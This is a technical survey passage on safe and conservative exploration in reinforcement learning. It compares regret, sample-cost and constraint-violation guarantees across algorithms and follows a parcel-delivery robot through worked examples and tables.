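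The weights make the estimate unreliable in long episodes because they multiply over the steps. If the new policy is 1.2 times as likely as the old one to take each of 20 recorded actions, that episode counts about 38 times (1.2²⁰). A few episodes then dominate the estimate. COPTIMIST caps the weights, and its proof assumes that all policies overlap enough for the estimates to stay reliable. In a test on a simulated car that has to climb a hill, the researchers also had to cap the uncertainty margins, because the algorithm took more than 5,000 episodes to converge without that cap. COPTIMIST never broke the constraint with the capped margins, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

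For neural networks, Daoudi and colleagues replaced importance sampling with a second network that predicts a policy's reward, and measured uncertainty by how much several such predictions disagreed. On simulated running and hopping robots, the learner stayed above the limit most of the time, but the researchers had to tighten the limit artificially because the networks overestimated rewards.

Other researchers compare a new policy with the baseline using only recorded data. In *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025), the new policy's return must, with high probability, be at least the baseline's return minus an allowed loss. A standard method, which *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes, copies the baseline's probability for any action that appears too rarely in the data and changes only the probabilities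 of the other actions.

A similar rule applies to language models that draw several answers to a question and return the one with the highest score. In *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026), the operator draws more than one answer only if a cautious estimate shows an improvement over drawing one. The guarantee behind this rule holds in the limit of large samples.

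### How much caution is necessary?

Efroni and colleagues acknowledged that conservative exploration has strong guarantees but judged that it performs poorly in practice because it is "too conservative". They attributed this to the need to build up a budget before exploring.

*Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (Cheng, 2026) shows that part of the caution comes from the test itself. When the baseline's reward is uncertain, a simple test subtracts 90% of the baseline's high estimate from the candidate's low estimate. Suppose the robot considers a policy identical to its baseline and knows only that both earn between 8 and 12. The test gives 8 − 0.9 × 12 = −2.8, which wrongly suggests that the policy falls short. Because the two rewards are equal, the policy is at least 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 above the requirement. Cheng's test estimates the difference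 between the two policies directly, so it doesn't count their shared uncertainty twice. Another version also recalculates the credit for past rounds as data come in, and never lowers credit already established.

The tests started with 20 earlier observations and ran for 200 rounds with a tolerance of 5 per cent. The reward is an average over 256 runs, relative to the baseline's reward.

| Safety test | Rounds on the baseline, varied early data | Reward | Rounds on the baseline, early data from baseline only | Reward |
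|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate estimates | 88.2% | 1.008 | 94.1% | 1.001 |
| Estimate of the difference | 19.4% | 1.056 | 91.8% | 1.001 |
| Difference, with past rounds recalculated | 0.5% | 1.061 | 12.1% | 1.019 |
| None | 0% | 1.061 | 0% | 1.027 |

None of the versions with a safety test broke the constraint. The learner without one broke it in 16.4 per cent of runs when its early data came only from the baseline. Cheng used a simulation in which rewards were linear in five known features and the noise level was known, conditions that suit the method. The result is an answer to Efroni and colleagues for bandits of this kind, but weak evidence about long tasks with many states, where a learner needs far more data to certify a policy.

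*Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) makes the limit stricter by requiring the learner to meet it in every round, and *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) applies the same rule to several agents that choose together.

A 10 per cent tolerance lets the parcel robot lose a million units of reward over a million episodes. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) instead limits the total loss. Under its algorithm, DUET, the expected loss relative to the baseline grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, even if an adversary sets the losses. DUET mixes the baseline with a learner, doubles the learner's share when the data show that it is ahead of the baseline, and restarts with a smaller share when the learner's own regret grows too large.

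This requires a baseline that already tries everything, if only rarely. In a routing problem, every road segment must be on some route the baseline sometimes uses, though it need not use the best route. Hu and colleagues show that without this coverage, keeping the loss to the baseline this small can force the learner's regret to grow almost in proportion to the length of the run. They also note that an algorithm in *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) keeps the loss below a fixed number if the learner knows the length of the run and the baseline takes every action with some probability.

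### When users give only preferences

All these rules assume that the learner sees a numerical reward. People find it easier to say which of two answers they prefer than to score them, and developers often fine-tune language models on such choices. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) studies a learner that shows a user two options in each round and sees only which one the user prefers.

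When users compare two options, their choices depend only on the difference between the options' values, so the choices would be the same if every option were better by the same amount. The learner therefore cannot work out a low estimate of its total reward from comparisons. Deb and colleagues prove that an earlier conservative algorithm can choose the baseline so often that its regret grows in proportion to time, even if the algorithm is given the baseline's exact value.

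They score each option by its probability of beating the best one available, a probability that is at most one half. If the baseline scores 0.4 and the tolerance is 10 per cent, the learner must average at least 0.36 per round. Each baseline round then leaves a margin of 0.04, so trying an untested option that scores near zero again uses up the margin from about nine baseline rounds.

Falling back to the baseline by showing it next to itself gives the learner no new information. Deb and colleagues instead show the baseline next to an option that the learner is still exploring. This always meets their constraint, which counts only the better of the two options. The user still sees the other option, which could be useless or offensive, so the guarantee suits search results better than medical advice.

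### When lost reward is the wrong measure

For the parcel robot, a limit on lost reward does not protect the people in the lobby. The baseline has an expected cost of 0.25 × 16 + 0.75 × 4 = 7, within the budget of 10. A robot that always crosses the lobby earns a reward of 16, which is 6 more than the baseline, so a conservative learner may switch to it as soon as it is sure of the reward. The expected cost then rises to 16, which is over the budget, but each crossing adds 7 to the bank, so the learner counts as safer under the rule.

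The baseline itself may also be harmful. If the company's plan crossed the lobby on 60 per cent of deliveries, its expected cost would be 11.2, yet a robot that copied the plan forever would satisfy every rule in this family.

A percentage limit also depends on where the reward scale puts zero. Adding 10 to the reward of every episode doesn't change which policy is best, but it raises the baseline from 10 to 20 and the permitted loss from 1 to 2. If the baseline earns close to 0, the learner can hardly explore. If rewards are negative, the baseline itself fails the rule, since 90 per cent of −10 is −9. A fixed floor like the one that Li, Huang and colleagues use avoids these problems, but someone has to choose it.

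Small permitted losses can add up if the baseline changes over time. Efroni and colleagues describe Achiam and colleagues' Constrained Policy Optimization as conservative exploration with a baseline that changes at every update, though that method aims to improve the policy each time. If a company only required each new version to earn at least 90 per cent as much as the last, the reward could fall from 10 to 4.8 after seven versions without breaking this rule. Comparing every version with the original policy prevents this.

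However, many organisations already run a policy they trust and know from their records what it earns, so they don't need to measure a separate cost, set a budget for it or prove that some policy stays strictly below that budget. In the website example, the harm is lost revenue, which the reward measures directly, so a conservative learner protects the company well.

When the reward doesn't measure the harm, matching the baseline's reward offers little protection, because a policy can earn the same 10 by behaving quite differently. Copying the baseline's actions wherever data are scarce offers more protection, because there the robot does what people have already seen and accepted. But once the robot has enough data on the lobby, it stops copying the baseline there, and if nobody has recorded a cost for frightening people, it will cross the lobby every time.

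## What does safety during learning cost in samples and reward?

A learner that keeps every policy within the budget earns less reward during training, which raises its regret, and needs more episodes to find a good policy. The two effects are linked. If the regret after K episodes is F√K, the average shortfall per episode is F/√K, which falls to ε after F²/ε² episodes. A safety rule that doubles the regret therefore quadruples the number of episodes needed to reach the same ε.

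### The extra factor in the proved bounds

Liu and colleagues (2021) compared the regret bound of OptPess-LP, whose policies are all safe with high probability, with that of OptCMDP, whose policies may exceed the budget. For long runs, the bound for OptPess-LP is larger by a factor of H/(τ − c0), the number of steps in an episode divided by the slack of the known safe policy π0. For the parcel robot, H is 20 and τ is 10:

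| Expected cost of π0 | Slack | Factor in regret | Factor in episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.3 | 11.1 |
| 9 | 1 | 20 | 400 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 200 | 40,000 |

Suppose a learner that may exceed the budget loses 20√K in reward over K episodes, or 20,000 after a million. A learner that never exceeds the budget could lose 50,000 if π0 has a cost of 2, and 400,000 if it has a cost of 9. The larger loss is 0.4 per delivery, about 3 per cent of the best safe policy's reward of 12. The delay is harder to accept, because training for 400 times as many episodes would take 33 years instead of a month.

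The last column has the same form as (H/ζ)², the factor added by requiring a final policy that meets the budget exactly. A learner with zero violation also meets that requirement, because a mixture of safe policies is safe. If π0 has the lowest constraint cost of any available policy, its slack equals ζ and the two factors are the same. In that case, a small slack increases these bounds no more for a learner that is safe throughout than for one that is safe only at the end.

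These factors compare upper bounds, so they also depend on how tight each bound is. Yu and colleagues list a bound for DOPE+ that is √H/(τ − c0) times the bound for OptCMDP. For the robot with c0 = 2, this factor is 0.56, so DOPE+ has the smaller bound even though it allows zero violation. Requiring safety during learning cannot speed up learning in the worst case, so the bound for OptCMDP must be loose.

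Stradi and colleagues offer a more even comparison, because they analyse three algorithms with similar techniques, all for rewards that an adversary may choose:

- **SV-OPS** picks policies whose optimistic costs meet the budget. Its regret and positive violation both grow like √K, and the slack does not appear in either bound.
- **S-OPS** tosses a coin between such a policy and π0, and has zero violation. Its regret bound is larger by a factor of H²/(τ − c0), or H²/(τ − c0)² if the slack is below 1.
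- **CV-OPS** does not know π0, so it spends a limited number of episodes finding a strictly safe policy and then runs S-OPS. Its regret has a similar factor, with the Slater constant ζ in place of τ − c0.

For the robot with c0 = 2, the factor between SV-OPS and S-OPS is 50. With the same slack of 8, the factor is 0.56, 2.5 or 50, depending on which algorithms one compares.

The violating learner's regret is also lower partly because the violations themselves earn reward. At 2/3 of a unit of reward per unit of excess cost, a positive violation of 20,000 accounts for up to about 13,000 units of the parcel robot's reward.

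### Why a small slack slows the learner

With little slack, the robot collects less useful data. In its first episode, S-OPS sets the odds of its coin toss as CSTRL does, so the robot tries something new on 44 per cent of deliveries if π0 has a cost of 2, but on only 9 per cent if the cost is 9.

A learner with uncertain cost estimates must also leave part of the budget unused, which can lower its reward. *Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Constraint Violations* (2021) derives its slack factor from this loss, for tasks without episodes and objectives more general than a sum of rewards. It bounds the gap between the best objective value achievable under the real constraint and under a slightly tighter one. The bound is proportional to 1/δ, where δ is the Slater constant.

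The parcel robot loses 2/3 of a unit of reward for each unit of budget it leaves unused, but a proof has to allow for a loss of up to H/ζ, or 3.3. A designer who knows roughly how much reward an extra unit of cost brings can therefore expect a smaller loss than the theorems allow for.

### A price that no algorithm can avoid

Better algorithms have lowered the upper bounds but cannot remove the bounds' dependence on the slack. Stradi and colleagues prove that a learner whose total violation grows more slowly than √K must have regret of order √K/ρ in some problem, where ρ is the largest slack of any policy.

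The proof uses two almost identical problems. Each has one state, one step per episode, two actions and a budget of 1/2. Every cost is random and is either 0 or 1.

| | Reward | Average cost, over-budget problem | Average cost, on-budget problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky action | 1/2 | 1/2 + e | 1/2 |
| Cautious action | 0 | 1/2 − ρ | 1/2 − ρ |

1. In the over-budget problem, a policy is safe only if it takes the cautious action with probability at least e/(e + ρ). To keep its total violation well below √K, the learner must take that action in about this share of the K episodes.
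2. The problems differ only by e in the average cost of the risky action. The proof sets e = √(2/K)/4, which is too small to detect reliably in K episodes.
3. The learner therefore takes the cautious action about as often in the on-budget problem, with probability of roughly 3/4 or more.
4. There the risky action is safe and is the best choice every time, so each cautious action loses 1/2.

With a million episodes, e is about 0.00035. A learner that is exactly as cautious as step 1 requires has these losses in the on-budget problem:

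| Slack ρ | Share of cautious actions | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.09% | 440 |
| 0.1 | 0.35% | 1,760 |
| 0.01 | 3.4% | 17,000 |

Knowing which action is safe, and its exact cost, would not help the learner, because that action is the same in both problems. The learner lacks information about the risky action, and the slack determines how cautious the learner must be without that information.

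The argument does not apply to a learner that may exceed the budget by a total of order √K, because it can take the risky action every time. In the over-budget problem, its total excess after a million episodes is then about 350, roughly a third of √K, and in the on-budget problem it loses no reward. This fits the results for algorithms with √K violation. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* improves an earlier regret bound of √K/ρ² or K^(3/4), whichever is smaller, to √K, which does not depend on the slack ρ. With ρ = 0.1 and a million episodes, the bound falls from about 32,000 to 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

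Stradi and colleagues state their theorem for positive violation, but step 1 uses only the total. The reasoning should therefore also apply to learners that let safe episodes offset unsafe ones, if their signed violation stays well below √K. The upper bounds are consistent with this, since OptPess-PrimalDual, which guarantees only a bounded signed violation, has the same factor of 1/(τ − c0) in its regret as OptPess-LP, which allows no violations.

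### What a poor starting policy adds

In OptPess-LP and DOPE, the slack of π0 multiplies the whole regret, even if other policies leave far more room. Zuo and Stradi show that this is avoidable. For learners with zero violation, they prove a lower bound of order

√K/ρ + 1/(dρ)

where d is the slack of the known safe policy and ρ again is the largest slack of any policy. Their algorithm matches the bound in K, d and ρ, up to logarithmic factors.

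A small d therefore causes a one-time loss of reward. In the proof, the learner has to rely on its starting policy for on the order of 1/(dρ) episodes and loses a fixed amount of reward in each. Ignoring constants, if costs lie between 0 and 1, with d = 0.05 and ρ = 0.3, the 1/(dρ) term is about 67, while √K/ρ is about 3,300 after a million episodes. Halving d adds another 67, whereas halving ρ doubles both terms.

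These formulas leave out how regret depends on the episode length H. The lower bound of SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) episodes for strict feasibility suggests the dependence. If a learner has zero violation and regret F after K episodes, the mixture of its policies is safe and falls short of the best safe policy by F/K. This mixture solves the strict feasibility problem with ε = F/K, so F must be at least of order H^2.5·√(SAK)/ζ.

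This equals the best possible regret without constraints, H^1.5·√(SAK), multiplied by H/ζ, which is the factor in the first table if π0 is the lowest-cost policy. The DOPE+ bound would then exceed the optimum by at most a factor of √S, which is 10 for the robot. This inference has a gap, because the strict feasibility bound applies to learners that are not given a safe policy at the start.

### Limits on every step

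When a safety limit applies at every step, some violations during learning are unavoidable. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, Xiong, Du and Huang (2023) give each state an unknown cost and call a state unsafe if its cost is above a limit. They measure violations by adding up the amount over the limit at every step of training, and they accept a policy only if it never reaches an unsafe state.

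Their algorithm, SUCBVI, assumes at first that states are safe. It also works backwards from states it has found to be unsafe, and avoids any state in which every action might lead to an unsafe one. For example, a robot on a steep ramp may be within the limit now but unable to stop before it reaches a crowded hall. SUCBVI's regret is of the same order as that of the algorithm it builds on, which has no safety rule. Its safety violation is of order √(ST) + S²AH², where T = HK is the total number of steps.

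No algorithm can do much better on violations. Suppose the parcel robot drives through a branching corridor to one of n rooms and stays there for the last two thirds of the episode. Staying in room 1 meets the limit exactly and earns no reward. Staying in any other room earns 1 per step and exceeds the limit by a small amount Δ. In alternative versions of the building, one of these other rooms also meets the limit.

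A robot that always goes to room 1 is safe, but it misses nearly all the reward in the alternative versions. To have low regret there, it has to look for the room that is both safe and rewarding. The original building has no such room, so every visit to a rewarding room is a violation. Xiong and colleagues choose Δ so small that the robot cannot quickly learn that no such room exists. They prove that any learner whose regret is at most T/24 in every problem has an expected violation of order √(ST) in some problem. With 50 rooms, 20 steps and a million episodes, Δ is about 0.001 per step. A robot that spends half of its episodes in the rewarding rooms then exceeds the limit by about 6,400 in total.

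Knowing a safe policy in advance would not help here, because room 1 is safe in every version. The coin toss that works under a limit on expected cost does not help either, because even one visit to an unsafe room is a violation, however rarely the coin selects it.

The violation is smaller if unsafe states are easy to recognise. In the proof, Δ gets smaller as training gets longer. If every unsafe state instead exceeds the limit by at least a fixed gap g, the violation of SUCBVI stays below about S/g + S²AH², however long training lasts. The term S²AH² covers episodes in which an action leads to a state it has never led to before. For 100 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, this term is 16 million. The robot can exceed the limit by at most 20 per episode, so the bound is trivially true for the first 800,000 episodes.

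Xiong and colleagues also show that a safety rule can make an easy problem hard. They add one unsafe state that every learner can reach immediately and that earns slightly more than anything else. Without a constraint, a learner quickly finds this state and stays there, but with the constraint it has to compare many safe options whose rewards are nearly equal. For T = one million steps and one setting of the construction, regret rises from about 32 to at least 1,000, ignoring constants and the size of the problem. The lower bound applies to any learner whose expected violation is at most of order √T. The safe options have zero safety cost, so the extra regret does not come from caution near a limit.

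### Why a reward floor is cheaper

Conservative exploration, in which reward may not fall far below that of a baseline policy, has a much smaller price. Li, Huang and colleagues cite a lower bound that Yang and others proved in 2022:

√(H³SAK) + H³SAΔ0 / (κ(κ + Δ0))

Here κ is the tolerated loss per episode and Δ0 is how far the baseline falls short of the best policy. The constraint adds only the second term, which does not depend on K. StepMix and EpsMix have upper bounds of the same form, so no algorithm can do much better.

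For the parcel robot with a baseline reward of 10, a floor of 9 and a best reward of 16, κ is 1 and Δ0 is 6. The added term is then about 2.7 million, ignoring constants. After a million episodes, the √K term is smaller, at 1.8 million. After 100 million episodes, the √K term is about 18 million, while the added term is unchanged.

The likely reason is that the best safe policy usually uses the whole cost budget, but its reward is always at least κ above a reward floor. If the policy with the highest reward is unsafe, the best safe policy must use the whole budget, because a policy under budget could mix in a little of the unsafe one and get more reward.

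The proofs support this explanation. In the construction by Stradi and colleagues, the best action in the on-budget problem has a cost of exactly 1/2. If its cost were 1/2 − g, the learner would need only about 1/g² episodes to see that it is safe and so tell the two problems apart. The argument would then give a loss of order 1/(gρ), however long training lasted. With g = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1, this is about 200, ignoring constants.

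The formulas also correspond. In the bound for reward floors, κ is the baseline's room above the floor, and κ + Δ0 is the best policy's room, which is the largest any policy has. The added term therefore has the same form as the 1/(dρ) that Zuo and Stradi prove for budgets, multiplied by the loss Δ0 in each baseline episode and by the size of the problem. Reward floors have no counterpart to √K/ρ. This correspondence is an inference from the two sets of results, and no theorem here covers both.

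If it is right, the extra regret from requiring zero violation under a budget should also be one-off whenever the best policy's cost is below the budget. With a budget of 17, for example, the robot could always cross the lobby at a cost of 16. Once it had estimated that cost to within 1, the budget would no longer restrict it. The regret bounds of OptPess-LP and DOPE do not reflect this, because their slack factor is the same however far the best policy's cost is below the budget.

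### Exploring without a reward

*Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) seems to contradict the lower bounds. It studies a learner that first explores without a reward signal, using only policies that stay within a cost budget. Afterwards a designer specifies a reward and possibly a new cost budget, and the learner must produce a good policy from the data it already has.

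Like OptPess-LP, their method, SWEET, plays π0 until it can certify that π0 satisfies the safety constraint with some margin. It then plays whichever policy certified as safe its model is most uncertain about, and stops once that uncertainty falls below a threshold.

Exploring only safe policies also teaches the learner about unsafe ones. Suppose always crossing the lobby is unsafe, but the robot can safely cross it with a small probability and otherwise follow π0. Huang and colleagues measure uncertainty with a concave function, so the uncertainty about a mixture is at least the weighted average of the uncertainties about its parts. If the learner has little uncertainty about the mixture, it cannot have much about the lobby policy. The proof scales costs so that an episode costs at most 1. The uncertainty about any policy is then at most 2/κ̃ times that about the certified ones, where κ̃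 is a part of π0's slack. With κ̃ = 0.2, an uncertainty of 0.01 about the certified policies means an uncertainty of at most 0.1 about any policy.

Without a constraint, the method needs about HS²A/ε² episodes, which matches the best earlier result. With safe exploration and no constraint on the final policy, it needs about

(HS²A / Δ²) × (1/ε² + 1/κ²)

where Δ is the largest slack of any policy during exploration and κ is the slack of π0. A poor π0 adds only a term that does not depend on ε, just as a small d adds only a one-off term in the bound of Zuo and Stradi.

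The phrase "nearly no additional" is therefore accurate only if the slack Δ is treated as a constant. In scaled costs, the robot's budget is 0.5. If the lowest-cost policy has a cost of 2, its scaled cost is 0.1, so Δ is 0.4 and 1/Δ² is 6.25. If that policy has a cost of 9, Δ is 0.05 and 1/Δ² is 400. These are the same factors as in the first table. If the final policy must also meet a budget, the bound gains another factor of 1/Δ², for a total factor of about 39 in the first case and 160,000 in the second.

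The assumptions also make the task easier than in the other results. The learner knows the cost of every action in every state from the start, so it has to learn only where its actions lead. It has no regret because no reward has been specified yet, so staying well below the budget while exploring loses nothing that counts in the theorem. The baseline task is also demanding, since preparing for every possible reward takes about S times as many episodes as learning for a single one.

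Xiong and colleagues have a similar result for step-wise limits. Their exploration method needs extra episodes that grow like 1/ε, while the main term grows like 1/ε². For the robot with ε = 0.5, the extra episodes add about 12 per cent, ignoring constants. The addition is small partly because the method permits violations of order √(ST) while it explores.

### The price of each guarantee

The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. "Necessary" means that a theorem rules out a substantially lower price in the worst case.

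| Guarantee | Assumption | Price | Proved necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final policy within the budget, violations allowed in training | some policy has slack ζ | (H/ζ)² times as many episodes | yes |
| Positive violation of order √K | a safe policy exists | no slack factor in the regret | no price to prove |
| Total violation below order √K | some policy has slack ρ | regret of order √K/ρ | yes |
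| Zero violation of a cost budget | a known policy has slack d | regret of order √K/ρ + 1/(dρ) | yes, in K, d and ρ |
| Few violations of a limit on every step | some policy never reaches an unsafe state | violation of order √(ST) | yes, if regret is to stay low |
| Reward floor in every episode | a known baseline and a tolerance κ | a one-off addition to the regret | yes, up to its exact size |
| Zero violation while exploring without a reward | a known safe policy and known costs | (H/ζ)² times as many episodes | not proved |

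## Do the guarantees hold for neural-network agents?

The guarantees mostly do not hold for neural-network agents. The proofs of zero or small violation rely on visit counts, and a neural-network agent almost never sees the same state twice. Researchers instead either prove safety under extra assumptions, which are hard to check, or measure it in experiments, many of which test only the final policy.

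### What is lost outside small tables

A parcel robot with 100 states, 4 actions and 20 steps needs 8,000 counters. If it instead sees through a camera with 64 by 64 pixels and 256 shades of grey, there are more than 10^9,800 possible pictures, so nearly every picture is new and has a count of zero. OptPess-LP could then never certify a new policy as safe and would play π0 forever, while OptCMDP would treat every unfamiliar state as having zero cost.

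A neural network avoids this problem by estimating the cost of a new picture from similar ones, but its estimate does not come with an interval that contains the true value with a known probability. A common substitute measure of uncertainty is the spread of predictions across an ensemble, which is a group of networks trained separately on the same data. The spread gives no warning when all the networks make the same mistake. If no training picture showed a glass door, for example, five networks may all predict the cost of an open corridor for a picture of one.

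Neural-network agents also lose the guarantee of finding the best policy that meets the budget, which a linear program provides. Training changes a network's weights in small steps, each following a gradient, the direction that improves the result fastest. The learner estimates this gradient from a limited number of episodes. The steps can lead to a mediocre policy, and errors in the estimate can push the policy over the budget.

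*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) tested five algorithms for constrained problems on a simulated robot that had to reach goals while avoiding hazards. The limit was an average cost of 25 per episode, and all five algorithms exceeded it after training, with average costs from 27 to 65. The final policies of one of them, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), had an average cost of 42.6, although in theory each CPO update nearly satisfies the constraint. These averages come from only three training runs per algorithm.

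### How experiments measure safety

Benchmarks usually report the reward and cost of the final policy. According to Eckel and colleagues, the 2019 benchmark Safety Gym, by Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei, added the average cost per step over the whole of training as a measure of safety during learning.

The measures can give conflicting results. Suppose two learners each train for six episodes of 10 steps and update their policies after every two episodes. A step has a cost of 1 if the robot is too close to a person and 0 otherwise.

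| Episode | Costs of learner A | Costs of learner B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0111111110 | 0100100100 |
| 2 | 0000000000 | 0010010010 |
| 3 | 0000111100 | 0100001000 |
| 4 | 0000000000 | 0010000100 |
| 5 | 0000000000 | 0001000000 |
| 6 | 0000000000 | 0000001000 |

Researchers have used the following measures on such records:

- **Final cost** is the average cost per episode of the policy at the end. Here the last two episodes stand in for a separate test.
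- **Cost rate** is the sum of all costs in training divided by the number of steps.
- **Largest cost** is the highest average cost per episode of any policy played in training.
- **Safety probability** is the share of episodes with no cost at all, usually near the end of training.
- **EMCC** (expected maximum consecutive cost steps), which Eckel and colleagues propose, measures long unsafe stretches. For each episode, one divides the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps by the length of the episode. One then takes the highest value in each batch of episodes between updates and averages these values over the batches.

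| Measure | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|
| Final cost | 0 | 1 |
| Cost rate | 12/60 = 0.2 | 12/60 = 0.2 |
| Largest cost | 4 | 3 |
| Safety probability, last two episodes | 100% | 0% |
| EMCC | (0.8 + 0.4 + 0)/3 = 0.4 | (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3 = 0.1 |

Learner A looks better at the end, the two learners have the same cost rate, and learner B does better on EMCC because it never stayed near anyone for more than one step.

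Eckel and colleagues argue that one long violation does more harm than a few short ones, and that short visits to the edge of an unsafe area teach the learner more about where the edge is. They calculate EMCC separately for each third of training and average only the worst batches, such as the worst tenth.

They also built a small test in which an agent earns more the closer it gets to the centre of a circle, but most of the circle is forbidden and costs 1 per step. In the hardest version, CPO and a method called WCSAC had the same cost rate, 0.11, but in the last third of training EMCC was 0.20 for CPO and 0.50 for WCSAC. In its worst batches, WCSAC therefore spent about half an episode in the forbidden area without a break.

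EMCC can also mislead. In the same test, the multiplier method TRPO-Lagrangian learned to drive straight to the centre, at a cost of 9 per episode against a limit of 5. Because the direct route is short, its EMCC in the last third was 0.19, the lowest of the five algorithms, even though its cost rate of 0.21 was the highest. Eckel and colleagues therefore recommend reading EMCC together with the curve of costs over training. EMCC also gives little weight to harm that takes only one step, such as hitting a wall.

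### A network that overestimates danger

One early response to the missing confidence intervals was to make the network tend to overestimate risk. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2021) studied an agent that receives a signal of 1 when it fails catastrophically, for example by falling over, and 0 otherwise. They trained a safety critic, a network that predicts the probability of a later failure if the agent takes a given action.

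An ordinary critic learns only to match the recorded outcomes. The paper's critic has an extra training term that raises the predicted danger of actions the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions in the record. The two effects cancel for an action that is equally common under the policy and in the record. An action that the policy favours but has rarely tried gets a higher predicted danger than the data alone would give it.

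Before each step, the agent draws an action from its policy and takes it only if the predicted danger is below a threshold. Otherwise it draws again, up to 100 times, and if no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest predicted danger. The threshold is (1 − γ)(χ − F), where γ is the discount factor, χ is the permitted probability of failure per episode and F is the recent failure rate. When F exceeds χ, the threshold is negative, so no action can pass and the agent always takes the drawn action with the lowest predicted danger.

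Bharadhwaj and colleagues proved that after each training update, the new policy's probability of failure is, with high probability, at most χ plus error terms. One error term accounts for the change in the policy and contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 when γ = 0.99, so the bound is informative only if each update changes the policy very little. They also proved that the total number of failures during training grows like the square root of the number of samples if χ shrinks at the right rate.

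Neither result promises zero failures, which Bharadhwaj and colleagues consider impossible for an agent that learns about danger only from its own failures.

They then measured failures during training in five simulated robot domains covering navigation, manipulation and locomotion. Their method had up to 50 per cent fewer catastrophic failures than earlier methods for safe exploration. That is a large improvement in a simulator, but even in the best case about half of the failures remain, which is too many for a robot in a hospital.

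### Exploring with a way back

SOOPER, the algorithm from *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, uses a known safe policy π0 as a fallback within each episode. It combines π0 with a learned model of the environment:

1. An ensemble of networks learns to predict the next state from the current state and action. The spread of the predictions measures the uncertainty.
2. The learner uses this model to calculate the cost of following π0 from any point, with a surcharge at each step in proportion to the uncertainty there.
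3. In the real environment, before each action, the learner adds the cost so far in this episode to the surcharged cost of taking the action and then following π0. If the total is below the budget, it takes the action. Otherwise π0 chooses the action.
4. After the episode, the learner updates the model and its policy.

Ignoring discounting, suppose the parcel robot has used 5 of its cost budget of 10. Entering the lobby and then retreating under π0 has a surcharged cost of 4, for a total of 9, so the robot enters. Two steps later it has used 6.6. Going further before retreating has a surcharged cost of 4.2, which would bring the total to 10.8, so π0 takes over and leads the robot out. Because the check counts the cost already incurred, low cost early in an episode leaves more room for exploration later.

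The learner looks for better policies inside the model. A simulated episode ends when the rule in step 3 would switch to π0, and the learner receives a low estimate of the reward π0 would earn from there. It therefore benefits from finding routes that never trigger the fallback, if they earn more. A bonus for uncertain places encourages it to collect data there, which lowers the surcharge and widens the set of actions that pass the check. The simulated problem has no remaining constraint, so ordinary deep reinforcement learning can solve it without a multiplier.

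The proved claims concern the whole of training. With high probability, every episode's policy meets the budget, and regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The theorem needs three strong assumptions:

- The true environment always lies within the model's range of uncertainty.
- The environment is smooth, and the designer knows how fast it can change.
- From every state, π0 costs no more than the best safe policy would from there.

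The last assumption covers states that π0 would never reach by itself. For example, a policy that is safe because it always uses the back corridor will not work as a fallback if it cannot get the robot out of a crowded lobby.

The cost that the theorem adds for uncertainty can also be very large. For a state described by four numbers, a discount factor of 0.99, random noise of size 0.1, and the remaining constants set to 1, each unit of uncertainty adds 2,970 units of cost. An uncertainty of about 0.0034 at a single step would use up the robot's cost budget of 10.

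The safety of the neural-network version has been measured in experiments but not proved, because no theorem shows that an ensemble's spread is wide enough to contain the truth. The researchers trained π0 for five simulated tasks in a simulator with the wrong dynamics, then let SOOPER learn in the correct one. They recorded the largest cost during training, estimated from 128 episodes at a time, and repeated each experiment five times. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit on all five tasks. Its final reward roughly matched or exceeded that of every other method that stayed within the limit.

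SOOPER also met the constraint in a task with 64-by-64-pixel camera images, and in another task where π0 came from two million recorded steps. In the test on real hardware, a fast remote-controlled car had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. Over five training runs, the car earned roughly twice as much reward as with π0 and stayed within the constraint throughout.

This is the strongest evidence here that an agent built from neural networks can learn safely outside a simulator. It comes from one car doing one task, starting from a good policy. The constraint limited average cost, so individual runs could exceed it.

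### Enlarging a safe zone

In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) require every step of training to be safe, whereas a budget on average cost allows some unsafe steps. Their method, SEE (safe equilibrium exploration), confines the agent to a feasible zone, a set of states and actions from which it can always continue without breaking the constraint.

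The agent starts with an uncertain model, which lists all the next states that might follow each action in each state. SEE then alternates between calculating the largest zone that is safe for every next state on the lists and collecting data throughout that zone to shorten the lists. Inside the zone, observing an action once in a state is enough to determine the next state, because the environment is deterministic. Outside the zone, SEE has no data and relies on smoothness, the same kind of assumption that Gaussian-process methods make.

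Suppose the parcel robot is on a landing and stairs begin at position 5. The robot has already tried a gentle push at position 2, which took it to position 3. For a push 1 unit harder from the same position, the model allows next positions from 2 to 6. The designer knows that the next position changes by at most L = 1.5 for each unit of push, so the harder push must end within 1.5 of position 3, which rules out 5 and 6. If the robot already has safe actions at positions 2, 3 and 4, the harder push joins the zone without the robot ever having tried it. With L = 2.5, position 5 would remain possible and the push would stay forbidden.

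Yang and colleagues proved that the zone never shrinks and the lists never grow. In a finite problem, the process stops after finitely many rounds, when neither can improve. They also showed that the zone can grow only if data from inside it provide information about actions outside it. The final zone may still be smaller than the largest one possible with perfect knowledge.

SEE was tested on three classic control problems with small tables of states and actions and no neural network. No violation occurred during exploration.

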